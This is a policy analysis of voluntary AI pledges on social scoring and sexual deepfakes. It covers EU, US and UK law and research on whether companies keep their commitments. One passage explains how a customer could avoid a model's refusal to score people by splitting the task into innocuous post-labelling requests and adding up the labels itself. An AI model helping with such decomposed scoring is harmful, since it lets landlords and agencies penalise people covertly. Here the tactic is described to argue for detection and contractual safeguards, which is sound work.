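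Companies can't yet look to enforcement for guidance on harder cases. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that no regulator had announced any action under the scoring ban. But the Commission expects providers and deployers to be able to show regulators which data they used and why those data were relevant. A pledge can similarly require customers to write down their sources and purpose before they score anyone.

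### UNESCO's recommendation and the Chinese example

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Its adoption shows that governments far beyond Europe accept the principle. But the Recommendation doesn't define social scoring, so a company couldn't use it to decide whether a credit score is acceptable.

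The Chinese government does not assign every citizen a single national score, though many people imagine social scoring that way. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University concluded in a 2018 study that China's social credit system was closer to a collection of initiatives with a similar logic than to one integrated whole. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who have failed to obey judgments, often by not paying debts, and those on it can't buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains. Some cities have tried points schemes, and much of the rest of the system concerns companies.

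A pledge against a national citizen score would ban something hardly any customer would request. It would not cover blacklists, which label people instead of scoring them, or a private company's ratings of a few hundred tenants.

### Three cases

The table applies the European conditions to three uses of AI: a landlord scoring applicants from their social media posts, a lender scoring borrowers from their payment history, and a welfare agency using nationality to estimate the risk of fraud.

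| Condition | Landlord | Lender | Welfare agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates people on data covering a period | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses claimants' records |
| Uses behaviour or traits | Posts | Payments | Nationality |
| Treats low scorers worse | Refuses a flat | Refuses a loan or charges more | Inspects them or stops payments |
| Uses data from an unrelated context | Yes | No | Yes, if nationality serves as a sign of dishonesty |
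| Treats them unjustifiably or disproportionately | Probably | Not if it follows consumer law | Yes |
| Result | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

The score draws on all of a person's posts, so the landlord's best defence, that posts about loud parties are relevant to a tenancy, would cover only a few of them. People also write most posts for friends and would not expect a letting agency to grade them. The Commission's examples of banned scoring include a government system that rates people partly on their online activity and makes it harder for those with low scores to rent a flat.

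The lender's score is lawful only while it uses relevant data. Adding unrelated personal characteristics would put the score in the banned category.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing that person with others who have similar characteristics. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this is profiling, and that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling didn't ban credit scores, but it made it harder for an agency to argue that only the lender makes a decision. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to social scoring, where one organisation may calculate the score and another act on it. A pledge therefore has to cover customers that sell scores as well as those that use them.

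A welfare agency may need to know a claimant's nationality to check whether they are entitled to a benefit, but that does not justify treating nationality as evidence of fraud. The Dutch tax authority did this when it used nationality as one indicator in its system for picking out risky applications for childcare benefits. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Commission describes a very similar system as an example of banned scoring. In that example, officials label families as acting with deliberate intent or gross negligence, stop their benefits and demand repayment. The label also disqualifies families from standard debt repayment arrangements, and many fall into severe hardship.

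Removing nationality from such a system wouldn't necessarily make it fair. The Commission also objects to fraud scores that use a claimant's internet connection or family status, and either could partly substitute for nationality.

### What the companies' policies ban

AI developers already restrict social scoring through acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may do with their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers, describes a long history of similar rules for digital technology, which companies have enforced unevenly.

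OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both ban social scoring in some form, as did Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* in July 2025. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* don't mention it, though their other rules may apply.

| Company | Closest rule | What the policy covers | Landlord's score from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
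| OpenAI | No "evaluation or classification of individuals" by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | OpenAI's services | Banned |
| Anthropic | No scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent" | All its products and services, including through resellers | Banned, unless the agency notifies applicants or they consent |
| Microsoft | No "social scoring or predictive profiling" that would lead to unfair or harmful treatment | Microsoft's AI services | Banned if refusing the flat is unfair or harmful |
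| Google | No tracking without consent; no harmful automated decisions in areas such as housing without human supervision | Services that refer to the policy | Unclear if a human supervises |
| Meta | No discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in housing, credit or benefits | Llama 3 | Banned only if it counts as such conduct |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest, because it applies even when there is no harm. Read literally, it would stop a teacher from using ChatGPT to assess how well pupils work together. OpenAI is unlikely to enforce it that way, so customers have to guess which uses are actually prohibited. The same policy allows high-stakes decisions about credit and housing if a human reviews them, and many of those decisions involve evaluating people. For Europe, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* separately lists assigning a social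 score among the banned uses.

Anthropic's rule has the opposite weakness. It could mean that customers need both notice and consent, or that either is enough. If notice is enough, a letting agency could comply by adding a sentence to its application form. Even consent means little when every agency asks for it and the applicant needs a home. Anthropic once prohibited social scoring for businesses, but the current rule applies to every user.

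Anthropic also requires customers to have a qualified person review any AI recommendation to approve, reject or rank a rental application, and to tell the applicant that they used AI. But internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation are exempt. An agency could calculate the score itself from the model's summaries of each applicant's posts, then argue that this rule doesn't require it to notify the applicant.

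Governments may get different terms from other customers. Anthropic can agree on tailored restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions case by case. Neither company says it has made an exception for social scoring. But governments ran some of the most harmful known scoring systems, so a pledge should require companies to publish any such exception.

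Meta's position on social scoring with its chatbot is uncertain. *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, an issue of Somantix Ledger's newsletter on changes to companies' terms, reported in 2026 that Meta had removed a ban on harmful classification of people from its global terms. The next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had added a ban on social scoring to its global acceptable use policy. Meta may just have moved the ban from one document to the other.

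Open-weight models are the largest gap, because only the licence can restrict what customers do with a downloaded copy. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a downloadable model meant for local use in tasks such as document analysis, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its licence, Apache 2.0, is open-source and doesn't restrict how people use the software. A letting agency could use the model to read applicants' posts without Meta knowing. Developers must choose between an unrestricted licence like this and an enforceable ban on scoring.

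### How models behave when asked to rate

Experiments on rating don't yet measure how often current models agree to score a real tenant or claimant, though the closest work tests parts of the problem.

In July 2026, *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* tested six models, including Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5, on 73 stereotype statements. Each statement had three versions, one about the group the stereotype targets, one making an equivalent claim about a comparison group, and one rewriting the first in the style of social media. The models rated from 1 to 5 how widely society shares each view. All 1,314 requests produced a usable number, so no model refused. This is weak evidence about social scoring, because the models were estimating public opinion about groups, not judging individuals. But it suggests that a company shouldn't count on a model to refuse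 a request for a number just because the subject is sensitive.

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) comes closer to rating people. The study had several models rate invented personas, tested whether each model's ratings were consistent across repeated runs, and compared the models with one another and with human raters. These checks matter because earlier studies found that models can underrepresent the variety of human opinion, inherit culturally skewed norms, and give inconsistent comparisons when used as judges. For a tenant, this kind of inconsistency could mean that the outcome depends on which model the agency uses.

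Older evidence suggests that the writing style of a post can bias a model's decision about its author. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, then asked for a verdict in a hypothetical trial of the writer. The models convicted about 69 per cent of the writers of African American English and 62 per cent of the others, although nobody had mentioned race. Newer models may do better, but a similar bias could affect the landlord's score, because the landlord would be giving a model the same kind of text.

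### Why image-style filters fail

A filter for sexual images can examine the finished picture, but a social scoring request often looks like ordinary text analysis. A letting agency, a novelist testing a character or a psychologist studying first impressions could each ask, "How reliable does this person sound, from 1 to 10?" All three would get the same number, but only the agency would use it to refuse somebody a home.

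A customer can also get scores without asking the model for them. Suppose an agency has 2,000 applicants with 50 posts each. It sends 100,000 requests, each asking whether one post is aggressive, mentions a party or neither. A spreadsheet then gives every applicant 100 points and takes off five for each aggressive post and three for each one that mentions a party. The model has only labelled posts, as it does when social networks use it to moderate content. The agency could also label the posts with a small downloaded model, or with a list of keywords and no language model.

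A company should still train its hosted models to refuse when a user openly asks for a score to punish people for unrelated behaviour. This would stop careless users, but others could avoid the refusal by not stating the purpose.

### Safeguards and their privacy costs

**Customer checks** let a supplier learn the purpose of a request when the request doesn't include it. As with image models, the supplier can ask a business what it will build before giving it access. For scoring, the useful questions are where the data come from, what decision the score affects and what happens to people with low scores. The people being scored lose almost no privacy, since the supplier doesn't need their names. Businesses have to reveal their plans, and some will lie. The checks are most practical when limited to tenant screening firms, lenders, insurers and public agencies, because asking every customer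 would be slow and mostly pointless.

Contracts make the answers enforceable. The European Commission expects providers to exclude banned practices in their terms of use and to act when they learn that a particular customer is breaking those terms. A contract can also require the customer to tell people that it has scored them and which sources it used. Without that notice, a rejected rental applicant has no reason to suspect a score and no basis for a complaint. Landlords need little new data to send the notice because they already have applicants' contact details.

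To detect bulk scoring, a company has to look across requests. A reasonable warning sign is thousands of requests that share one template, differ only in the person described, and each return a single number. But the stereotype study and a university marking essays would both match part of that pattern, so false alarms would be common. An agency that splits its work into single posts might also escape detection.

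This is also the most intrusive safeguard. A company would have to analyse the activity of all its business customers, and the records contain details of applicants who never agreed to deal with the company. The Commission warns that monitoring for misuse should not become general monitoring of deployers. A company can limit the intrusion by comparing templates, request counts and answer lengths first. Staff would read the content only after recording a reason to suspect the account. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no records, so it has to rely on contracts and audits for them.

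An auditor can test a scoring product with pairs of invented people who are identical except for one trait, such as nationality. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for the average difference at 95 per cent confidence is:

1.96 × 10 ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs the margin is about two points, and with 400 it is about one. The auditor should also compare how many people in each group fall below the cut-off, since a small average difference can change many outcomes if most applicants score close to the cut-off. Testing with invented people avoids privacy risks, but it can't show how the product treats the people it actually scores. Checking that may require sensitive records of ethnicity or health, which an independent auditor could examine on the customer's own systems, taking away only the totals.

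Complaints can reveal scoring that the other safeguards miss. A complainant will usually know the landlord's name but not which company's model the landlord used, so AI companies would need a shared form or an agreement to forward complaints. The form should ask only for the name of the business, the decision and the date, because a company that had to search its records for a complainant by name would be building the kind of profile the promise is meant to prevent.

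### Wording for a promise

The wording below keeps the European distinction between related and unrelated data but doesn't treat consent as an excuse. A company that wants to keep releasing models under unrestricted open-source licences would have to exempt them openly from the first promise.

> "Social scoring" means using AI to rate, rank or label people by their behaviour or personal traits, from data that cover a period of time, where the result contributes to treating someone worse and either (a) the data come from a part of life unrelated to the decision or (b) the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. This applies even if the person agreed, a human makes the final decision, or one organisation calculates the score and another uses it. We will (1) ban social scoring in the terms of every service we offer and the licence of every model we release, whatever its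 size or age; (2) before we let a customer use our services to rate people for housing, credit, insurance, work, education or public benefits, obtain a written account of its data sources, the rating's purpose and the consequences of a low rating; (3) require that customer to tell each person that it has used AI to rate them, which sources it used and how to challenge the result; (4) check our services for signs of bulk scoring, using patterns of activity first, and read customers' content only for a recorded reason; (5) test each new language model on at least 400 pairs of invented people who differ in a single trait, and publish how often it agrees to rate them and the average difference in its ratings; (6) accept complaints from anyone who believes a customer has scored them, without requiring an account, and reply within 30 days; and (7) publish each year the number of customers we refused,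 warned or cut off for social scoring, and every exception we granted, including those for governments.

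## Deciding what to leave to law

The White House commitments of July 2023 were to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. That wording leaves open how much of an issue a law must cover, and whether a law in one place can end a promise a company made to everyone. The European Union has gone further than any pledge on sexual deepfakes by banning systems that generate them. Britain has made it a crime to make or supply nudification tools, while American federal law deals with publication and removal. None of these laws replaces the 2023 promises on red-teaming, security and public reports.

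### The European ban

The European Union added the ban on nudification apps to its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose main purpose was to simplify the Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the governments of the member states and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The regulation was published in July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Nine months from first draft to binding rule is fast for a law, though lawmakers were able to add the ban to a bill already in progress.

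The ban concerns realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular creation or alteration. A parallel ban covers systems that generate CSAM. A company may not put a system on the market if either of these descriptions fits it:

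- **The system's intended purpose is to make the banned material.** An app for making nudes of real people can stay lawful only if it reliably collects proof of consent.
- **The system makes such material foreseeably and reproducibly, and reasonable safeguards are missing.** This applies only if users can get the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The safeguards must reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

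Neither case has a capability threshold, and the AI Act's compute thresholds don't apply. The second test is based on a system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions, so both a company that still offers an image generator from 2022 and the maker of a new flagship model must meet it.

The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Drafters borrowing this test should take the wording from the regulation itself, because the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases "reasonable and adequate" as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which could lead to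 a different result in a dispute.

The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people from the definition if no intimate parts are visible and the people aren't engaged in explicit activity. Many of the images that made Grok notorious showed women in bikinis, and a system that produced only those would be lawful under this ban. The preamble also excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, and edits to an existing intimate picture that don't increase the exposure, such as changing the background.

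The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. A model that draws nudes of a real person only after weeks of fine-tuning probably needs "significant technical modification", but it is much less clear whether adding a ready-made variant with a few clicks counts as such. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a file of weights might not count by itself. The Act's definition of supplying a system on the market also requires commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a variant for free may be outside the ban.

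### Deployers and private users

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising studio that makes car adverts with a badly protected image generator doesn't break it, even if the generator's provider does. Producing the material by accident doesn't break it either. But a deployer who gets round a provider's safeguards to make a nude image of someone does break the ban, even though the system is lawful.

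Most people who make fake nudes aren't deployers under the AI Act, because its definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A boy using an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce such images and then share them publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

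### Fines

The highest fine for breaking one of the AI Act's bans is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, which makes the maximum much smaller for nudify sites. By Mantzarlis and Lakatos's upper estimate, the sites they studied take in an average of about $420,000 a year, and 7 per cent of that is roughly $30,000.

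The 2026 regulation extended the lower maximum fine to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, but only for lesser breaches. A small mid-cap that breaks one of the bans still faces a fine of up to €35 million. Member states can also use warnings and other non-monetary measures, and losing access to the European market may matter more to a small nudify site than the fine does.

The Commission's AI Office will supervise most of the large companies' own products. With some exceptions, it has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both, and for systems inside very large online platforms. X is one of those platforms, so the AI Office would supervise Grok's photo feature there. A national authority would normally supervise a small app built on another company's model.

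### Support and criticism

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, supported the ban on nudify apps. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, criticised the wider reform package as a rollback of digital protections when the Commission proposed it. These positions are compatible because the regulation that introduced the ban also postponed other duties. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. The ban on social scoring already applies, but a lender whose credit score is lawful under that ban has an extra 16 months before it must follow the high-risk rules.

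### American rules on publishing and removal

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to "knowingly publish" intimate images of people without their consent. It covers synthetic images as well as authentic ones (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to offer a way to request removal, and to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim has to sign the request, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission recommends hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to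 the National Law Review.

A platform has 48 hours from the victim's request to remove an image, so the deadline does nothing to slow the production of new ones. At the rate of the Grok episode, about 400,000 more sexualised images of women would appear in that time, although many might not meet the Act's definition of an intimate image.

The FTC wrote to major platforms on 11 May to remind them of the deadline. Victims can now report platforms that ignore a valid removal request or have no process for making one (FTC, 2026). The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It faulted them for giving victims no way to request removal, which could lead to a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. A company could fix this by adding a form and continue to sell its tool. The FTC says in its letter that this isn't a formal finding, and mentions its general power over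 unfair or deceptive practices, which might cover the tool itself.

In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act. A seizure does more than a warning letter because it takes the site offline at that address, but the operator can register a new one.

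Neither part of the Act lets a victim sue the person who made the image. The DEFIANCE Act would allow this, with damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with an assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, but it still needs House approval. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, which expired without a House vote.

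### Minnesota's suspended ban

The closest American counterpart to the European ban is a Minnesota law. Since 1 August 2026, it has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's case-tracking page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

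xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much of it. The trial judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. But on 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. xAI told the court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such images, and it has begun to sue users who it says evade them.

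Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudify apps and xAI's Grok, but still considers the law badly drafted, far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". The European ban avoids some of this difficulty because it exempts material made with consent and general systems with adequate safeguards. European legislators also defend it in the preamble as a closely tailored limit on freedom of expression. An American legislature could copy those exceptions, though they might not satisfy an American court.

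A voluntary pledge doesn't face this obstacle, since the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. If courts strike down laws like Minnesota's, pledges may be the main way to get safeguards built into image tools in the United States.

### British offences on making and tools

British law covers more stages than either the European ban or the Take It Down Act. Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime in England and Wales. New offences that took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, also made it a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to create it, even if nobody shares it.

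The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), it added offences covering tools that generate intimate images or CSAM, and these offences apply to companies as well as individuals. On 15 October the Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The Act's provisions start on different dates, so a company should check that each one is in force before relying on it.

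The government describes the CSAM offence as covering models "optimised" to create such material. That description fits a model fine-tuned on abuse images, but it fits a general image generator with poor safeguards much less well. The second European test was written specifically for such generators.

MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Act also requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and to prevent people from uploading them again. Executives can become personally liable. The government plans to extend the rules on illegal content to AI chatbots.

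### One picture under three legal systems

The laws overlap less than their shared subject suggests, because they regulate different stages.

| Law | The tool | Making an image | Spreading it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2026/1744 | Banned if built for the purpose or poorly protected | Banned for professional users | Left to other laws | Applies since 2 December |
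| Take It Down Act (US) | Not covered directly | Not covered | A crime; platforms must remove it within 48 hours | In force |
| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Not covered | Victims could sue in some cases | Victims could sue | Passed by the Senate in January |
| Minnesota's ban | Banned if it lets users undress people | Not covered | Not covered | On hold since 2 October |
| UK offences | Making or supplying a nudification tool is a crime | A crime | A crime; 48-hour removal duty | Offences on making and sharing in force; 2026 Act starts in stages |

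If the man who uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an online editor gets a realistic nude and keeps it on his phone, he has committed a crime in England, though the police are unlikely to find out. In France or Spain, the editor's provider may have broken the European ban if its safeguards were inadequate, but the ban doesn't apply to him. In the United States, he has broken neither part of the Take It Down Act. If he posts the picture, he commits a federal crime, and the colleague can have it removed once she finds it.

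Only rules about the tool can protect her before the picture exists, and these rules are the newest and least tested. The European ban had been in force for three days by 5 December, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret it.

### Work that remains for a pledge

A pledge is most useful where no law regulates the tool. X responded to differing laws by blocking Grok's photo edits in places where they were illegal. A pledge could instead require a company to apply the safeguards it has built for Europe in every country where it offers the product. This should cost little, because the company has already paid for the filters and tests. It would also protect people in countries where legislators may take years to act.

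Even in Europe, someone has to work out what "reasonable and adequate" means, because the regulation doesn't give a failure rate or a number of tests. It judges safeguards partly by the state of the art, so what careful companies do will influence what the law requires of the others. If several large companies promised that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at misuse would succeed, and published results to prove it, a rival that let through one in ten would find it hard to call its safeguards adequate.

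The same mechanism could work in the other direction if companies agreed on a weak standard and then cited it to regulators as normal practice. Regulators wouldn't have to accept it, because the preamble also requires that safeguards demonstrably work, but a joint standard from the biggest developers would still influence them. Outside experts and victims' groups should therefore help set the figure, and the pledge should require it to be tightened as methods improve.

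The European ban on CSAM systems allows red-teaming where national law permits it, so companies could also share the cost of an authorised tester in such a country. The ban doesn't require anyone to publish how often safeguards fail or how many lawful requests they block, so publishing those figures also depends on a pledge.

A pledge can cover some harms that fall outside the legal definitions. For example, it can cover a realistic AI-generated picture that shows a real woman in lingerie without her consent, which the European ban doesn't. It can also bind businesses that neither provide nor deploy the system, such as app stores, advertising networks and payment firms.

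A pledge shouldn't present a legal duty as a voluntary one. US law already requires the removal of reported images within 48 hours, so a promise to do that in the United States adds nothing. A promise to remove them within 12 hours, or to apply the 48-hour limit worldwide, would go beyond what US law requires.

Drafters also need a better ending than the one of 2023. Minnesota shows the problem, since a company could have argued that its promise lapsed there on 1 August, when the law took effect, and nobody could say whether it revived when the appeals court suspended the law two months later. A clearer clause might read:

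> This promise applies in every country where we offer a covered product. Where a law in force requires at least the same steps for the same products, we will follow that law, and the rest of this promise will continue. If a court suspends the law or a legislature repeals it, the whole promise will apply again from that day. We will publish a list of the parts we consider replaced and the law that replaces each.

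### Undertakings and binding commitments

Companies can also give a regulator undertakings, which are written promises to take particular steps. Britain's privacy regulator obtained them from ten AI developers in October 2026. Companies give undertakings without a court order, as they do pledges, but the regulator already has powers over the subject and can use them if a company breaks its promise. Data protection law is also suited to addressing the harms of weaker models, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whatever the size of the model that alters it.

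The European regulation has a stricter version. If the AI Office opens proceedings against a company, the company can offer commitments to comply, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It must reject commitments that wouldn't ensure compliance, and give its reasons. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied misleading information. It must also publish the decision, including the company's name and the main content.

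Breaking a binding commitment can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with €365 million in annual turnover, that would be up to €50,000 a day.

This route is open only to companies that the AI Office supervises, and only after the Office has begun proceedings, so it can't replace a pledge that companies sign in advance. But a well-drafted pledge could supply the text of a binding decision. A promise to make 3,000 test attempts before each release and publish the number that succeed could be copied in almost unchanged, unlike a general promise to take child safety seriously.

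## Checking whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would work on "protecting children". Checking whether they kept that promise requires deciding what evidence would count. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) decided this for all eight promises of 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and answered each one for all 16 signatories.

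### From a promise to an indicator

The seventh promise, for example, became four indicators, each with its own test, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. A company passed the first if its documents named a trust and safety team and showed that the team had enough resources, or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, although these teams typically handle abuse such as sexual deepfakes.

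Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because passes and failures were about equally common and two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the promises.

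### The scores

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3 per cent). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the two-month difference accounts for little of the gap. Apple signed in July 2024 and had only five months to do so.

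Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average was 17 per cent according to the study's abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero but the table of scores gives full marks. The lower average is probably right, because full marks would require a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and according to the text only Anthropic has one. Correcting the table would lower the overall average only to 52.7 per cent.

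The highest average, 92 per cent for watermarking, is misleading because many companies got full marks for having no audio or image models to watermark. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9 per cent.

### What the scores leave out

A company scored zero if the researchers found no public evidence, even if it had kept the promise in private. Only the promise on public reports required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promises.

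Scores could also be too generous. The researchers left out journalism and outside analysis, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn and NCMEC, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

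For sexual images, a bigger problem is that the researchers used each company's flagship model to score any indicator about a particular model. If the flagship was a language model, readers can't learn anything about the company's image generator from a good red-teaming score. The study also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because they might have taken the same steps without it.

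### Lessons for a wider pledge

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge as well as the companies. They recommend that a promise specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want promises to fit each company's role, since some signatories promised to guard model weights although they largely don't develop models. Finally, they want companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, and to say which measures are new and which they would have taken anyway.

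Without such rules, companies can judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding people who report flaws, but didn't specify that its reward programme covered AI systems. Anthropic publishes a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. The researchers praise the format but don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic has kept its commitments.

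A wider pledge would bring in more companies like those that scored poorly, so the reasons for their low scores matter. A lack of staff might explain Stability AI's 36.7 per cent, but not the scores of Apple or Nvidia. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, separates the companies more clearly than size or date of signing. Its six members averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. All six signed in July 2023, and the only other company to sign then, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from that of signing early. The later signatories may also have scored lower because the promises suited frontier developers better than companies that mainly sell business software.

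Drafters could learn more by giving every signatory the same short reporting form. If a company with a low score fills it in and its evidence holds up, its low score was due to poor disclosure. If a small company can't afford the tests, a shared set of test requests might help. A rich company that still reports nothing is probably unwilling. Fewer indicators would also make a wide pledge easier to check. With five per company, the same 480 judgements would cover 96 companies.

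### Reports on the sexual-image pledges

According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that companies report on their progress under the Safety by Design principles every three months. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that schedule, and the others chose to report once a year.

The first annual report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*) covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, link to reports they had already published, or both. Thorn looked for gaps between promises and practice only at companies that agreed to it. Thorn says it has not "independently confirmed, investigated or audited" what companies told it, so the report records their own claims.

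Some of those claims are weaker than they sound. Civitai reported that 100 per cent of the images and videos generated on its platform carry data about their origin, but Thorn listed a gap because users can remove that data. Mistral AI reported that it had checked 100 per cent of its datasets for child abuse material, but according to a footnote, the figure refers to a general filter for sexual content, which can miss such material. Google reported testing its models with more than 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluating over 700,000 responses in 2024, but its account of the tests doesn't include a failure rate.

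Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the year, reports that the companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery. It also concludes that outside assessors can find problems that a company's own staff miss. A common standard would give those assessors criteria to check companies against. In September 2025, a working group at the IEEE, an engineering standards body, voted to send a draft standard based on the principles to ballot.

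These reports also provide some evidence about the September 2024 White House pledge on sexual images, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both pledges. Anthropic promised the White House it would safeguard its training data from such images, but in the annual report it was still "in the process of adopting interventions" to keep CSAM and NCII out. The delay probably did little harm, since Anthropic released no models that could produce images in that period. Thorn's reports don't cover the other three signatories, Adobe, Cohere and Common Crawl, and Wang and colleagues scored only the 2023 promises. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces a new detection tool and guidance for developers, but it isn't a progress report on either pledge.

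### Four ways to enforce a promise

| Method | Evidence available | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public scoring | Published documents, and tests of products that anyone can use | Bad publicity |
| Independent audit | Internal records, if the contract allows access | Little, unless someone acts on the report |
| Purchasing conditions | Whatever the buyer's contract requires | The contract, and sometimes damages |
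| Consumer-protection law | Documents that a regulator can demand | Court orders, and in some cases fines |

Public scoring is the easiest method to start, because it doesn't need the companies' consent. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, uses an independent review panel. But if scorers rely on documents, a company can improve its score by writing better ones. Scorers can avoid this for sexual images by testing the products.

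### Who is qualified to audit

The signatories of the Joint Commitment of September 2026 have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the agreement doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

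Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, so stricter rules could bring it customers. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut, and its author could gain customers in the same way. Both writers' interest in the outcome is a reason to be wary of the specific qualifications they propose, but the gap they describe is real.

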